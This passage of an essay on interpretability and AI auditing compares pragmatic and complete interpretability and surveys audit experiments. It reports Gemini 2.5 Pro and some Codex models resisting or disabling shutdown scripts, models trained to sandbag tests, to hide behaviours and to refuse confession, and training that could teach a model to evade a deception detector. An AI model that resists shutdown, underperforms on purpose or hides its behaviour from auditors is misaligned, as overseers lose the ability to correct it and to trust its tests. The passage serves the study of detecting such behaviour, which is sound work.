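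### When most of the parts are understood

An explanation could fill some of the gaps that trials leave. Someone who understands a mechanism can work out what it will do with an untested input, if the explanation covers every part that affects the result.

Say that a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and that researchers understand any one of them with probability 0.9, which is Cammarata's estimate for the share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that have one main job. The chance that they understand all 20 is

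0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If the poles with two related jobs also count as understood, the probability of understanding each one is about 0.97, and the chance of understanding all 20 rises to about 0.54. For a behaviour that depends on 100 neurons, the chance is only about 0.05. To have a 95% chance of understanding all the neurons behind a behaviour that depends on 20, researchers would have to understand about 99.7% of neurons.

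These figures assume that whether researchers understand one neuron is independent of whether they understand the others. Without that assumption, a rate of 0.9 per neuron is compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.9 of understanding all 20 neurons in a behaviour. The chance is 0.9 if the neurons that nobody understands always occur together, in behaviours of their own, and 0 if every behaviour involves at least one of them. At a rate of 0.97, the chance is at least 1 − 20 × 0.03, or 0.4.

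Cammarata gives a reason to expect that the parts of a network are not independent problems. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece placed limits where the others can go. He suggests that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the most important parts. This is plausible for neurons whose neighbours are already understood. But the neurons that researchers understand last may have the most unusual functions, and a rare harmful behaviour could depend on them.

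An explanation can also tolerate some gaps. If up to two of the 20 neurons could go unexplained without harm, the chance of a good enough explanation at 0.9 per neuron would be about 0.68 instead of 0.12. That assumption is often fair for someone who wants to know how a network usually does something. An auditor trying to rule out an unwanted mechanism cannot make it, because the mechanism could be in the neurons that nobody understands.

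Nanda worries that someone could understand every neuron separately and still miss what neurons do in combination. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. To learn what a combination does, an auditor has to examine how later layers use it.

### Whether one property needs a full explanation

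An auditor may be able to verify one property of a network without explaining the rest of it. The bank in the loan example wanted to be sure that no applicant could reverse a refusal by changing the last digits of the sum requested. If every weight leading from those digits into the network is exactly zero, changing them cannot affect the decision on any application.

Ordinary training seldom leaves such exact zeros. Without them, the bank could try to calculate how much a small change in the input can alter the output. If it can prove only that each layer at most doubles a change, its bound for 30 layers allows the change to grow by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful, since the real effect may be tiny.

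Nanda's team looks for evidence about particular problems instead of guarantees. The team explains in its essay why it gave up trying to completely reverse engineer networks and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a concrete task, try the simplest methods first, and judge their work by whether it helps with the task. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda had already said he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

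The essay lists several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts often compensate. Modern models also use tools and produce long chains of reasoning and long conversations, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining. The team's impression is that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded so far by concentrating on the legible part, and it accepts methods that ignore the messy part or limit its effects.

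The team's example of partial understanding is the work on Sonnet 4.5. Nobody explained how the model recognised tests, but the researchers found the direction they needed by comparing its activity on one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

In another example, researchers gave Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They answered a question about a worrying behaviour without examining the model's weights.

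Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares looking at behaviour to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that if a developer stops a model from misbehaving without knowing why the remedy works, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working".

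The shutdown case gives both sides some support. The added instruction worked every time on Gemini, but Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted shutdown after receiving it. A fix that works because one model was confused may not work on another that resists for a different reason. Nanda's team could not investigate the Codex models because OpenAI does not release their weights.

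Gao also thinks that his goal has good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's internal activity with activity simulated from their explanation and see how much worse the model performs. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. But he points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to describe how a model did one simple language task. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, the smaller units that make up a head. The comparison favours his group somewhat, because it trained new models for the purpose.

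A commenter on Gao's essay asked what fully understanding a large model would let someone do. Nobody could hold every detail of the model in mind, so perhaps it means that a person could answer any particular question about it given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires understanding the whole network. If strong but uncertain arguments are enough, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's programme and Nanda's. A contributor to *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* sees a large difference, because complete interpretability might one day provide guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and pragmatic interpretability has no obvious equivalent.

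Another commenter on Gao's essay worried that developers might train models against the signals that pragmatic methods find. If they train a model until a deception detector stops responding, they reward any change that stops the response, including changes that only hide the deception. Training would then become adversarial, and the comparison with genomes and brains would be too optimistic. The commenter expects complete understanding to be harder to fool, and says that using the detector to choose between finished models creates less pressure to hide deception than training against it does.

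### Audits with a known answer

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a model to have a secret, then test how much access to its internals helps examiners who don't know the secret find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Nanda's team praises the experiment and counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But it also notes that the investigators had a collection of documents that included a few obviously suspicious ones used to train the goal into the model, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An examiner of a real model might have no such documents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that investigators can find a planted goal than that they need the weights to find it.

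Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

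An agent that could only chat with the audited model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% and needed only the model's outputs. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished texts for the audited model to continue. Five tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. These five tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that helped on easier models often made the agent worse on harder ones.

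The agent's limitations may partly explain these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent, which used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to reach the right guess from it. A skilled person might do better with the same tools, so the results measure what examiners can currently do with internal access more than what the weights contain.

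Another experiment suggests why direct questioning can work better than reading a model's activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also tested models with planted secrets, such as a word that the model must not say. Methods that used internal activity consistently did better than ordinary questioning. But when the auditors asked for the secret directly, the most effective method was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so on many runs the secret never appeared in its activity. The weights must still have contained it, but reading a fact from the weights is much harder than recognising it in activity.

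Examiners can also be allowed to change a model's weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that do worse on tests than they can, which would make a dangerous model look safe. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that deliberately underperformed and three that were honest. It gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the examiners. A second team first examined the models' outputs and used detectors that read their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Once it could retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

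Retraining was much better at correcting underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct example of a test answer was enough to bring the underperforming models up to their full ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues claim no statistical guarantees, since they had few models and one team of examiners. The examiners' opponents were also trying to defeat them, so the experiment was closer to the planted backdoors than to ordinary training. A model that started underperforming by accident might be easier to catch.

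Planted secrets allow experimenters to measure how often an audit misses something, which no audit of a real model can do. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of the time. Imagine that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has one is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045.

The audit has cut the risk from 10% to about 4.5%. Repeating it would reduce the risk by a much smaller factor if the agent keeps missing the same behaviours. The planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, and nobody yet has enough natural cases to tell which.
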